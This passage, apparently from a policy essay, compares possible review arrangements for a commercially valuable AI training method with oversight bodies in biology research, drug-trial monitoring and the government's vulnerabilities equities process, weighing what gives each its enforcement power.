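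A company could also keep the size of a saving sealed, as drug trials do with their results. The safety team would give the figure to one person outside management, and executives would not learn it until other researchers had checked that the fix worked on larger models. This would prevent a $200 million saving from becoming a reason to rush the safety check. The arrangement would be easy to try, although the seal would last only a few weeks, because the people planning the next run would need the number and rumours of a large saving would spread quickly.

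### What gives these bodies their force

The features in the table work partly because an outside body can punish people who ignore them. Under the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five years, which few university laboratories could survive. An AI company pays for its research with revenue and investors' money, so no funder has the same power over it. A government could attach conditions to the AI contracts it signs, but a company with a billion other users could decline such contracts.

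A drug company accepts a monitoring board largely because it needs the FDA's approval. If its staff had been looking at the interim results, the agency might not trust the trial, and the company cannot sell the drug without a convincing trial. The FDA can wait, but the company loses sales in the meantime. In the case of the invented method, the AI company needs nobody's approval before its next training run, and only the company loses by waiting. METR and the auditors under the White House accord can criticise its decisions but have no licence to withhold.

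The equities process rests on the president's authority over the agencies, and its charter is a policy, not a law. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), a critic named Wilson said that any administration could change the charter "with the stroke of a pen". A chief executive has similar authority over a company's staff and could create a review board just as quickly. But unlike the president, who has no financial stake in the NSA, a chief executive who abolished the board to use a valuable method would profit from doing so.

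The fields also differ in what people want to do with a finding. The flu researchers wanted to publish, and the board reviewed whether they should. An AI company will often prefer to keep a training method secret and use it, so a board that reviewed only publications would miss the main decision. The equities process is the closest match because it deals with people who benefit from secret use, but its results are also the hardest for outsiders to judge.

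Biology has not solved the problem of private research either. The older American rules applied mainly to institutions that took federal money, so they largely did not cover companies that paid for their own experiments. The 2025 order directs officials to develop a strategy to "govern, limit and track" certain research done without federal funding, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. If existing powers are too weak, officials are supposed to propose legislation.
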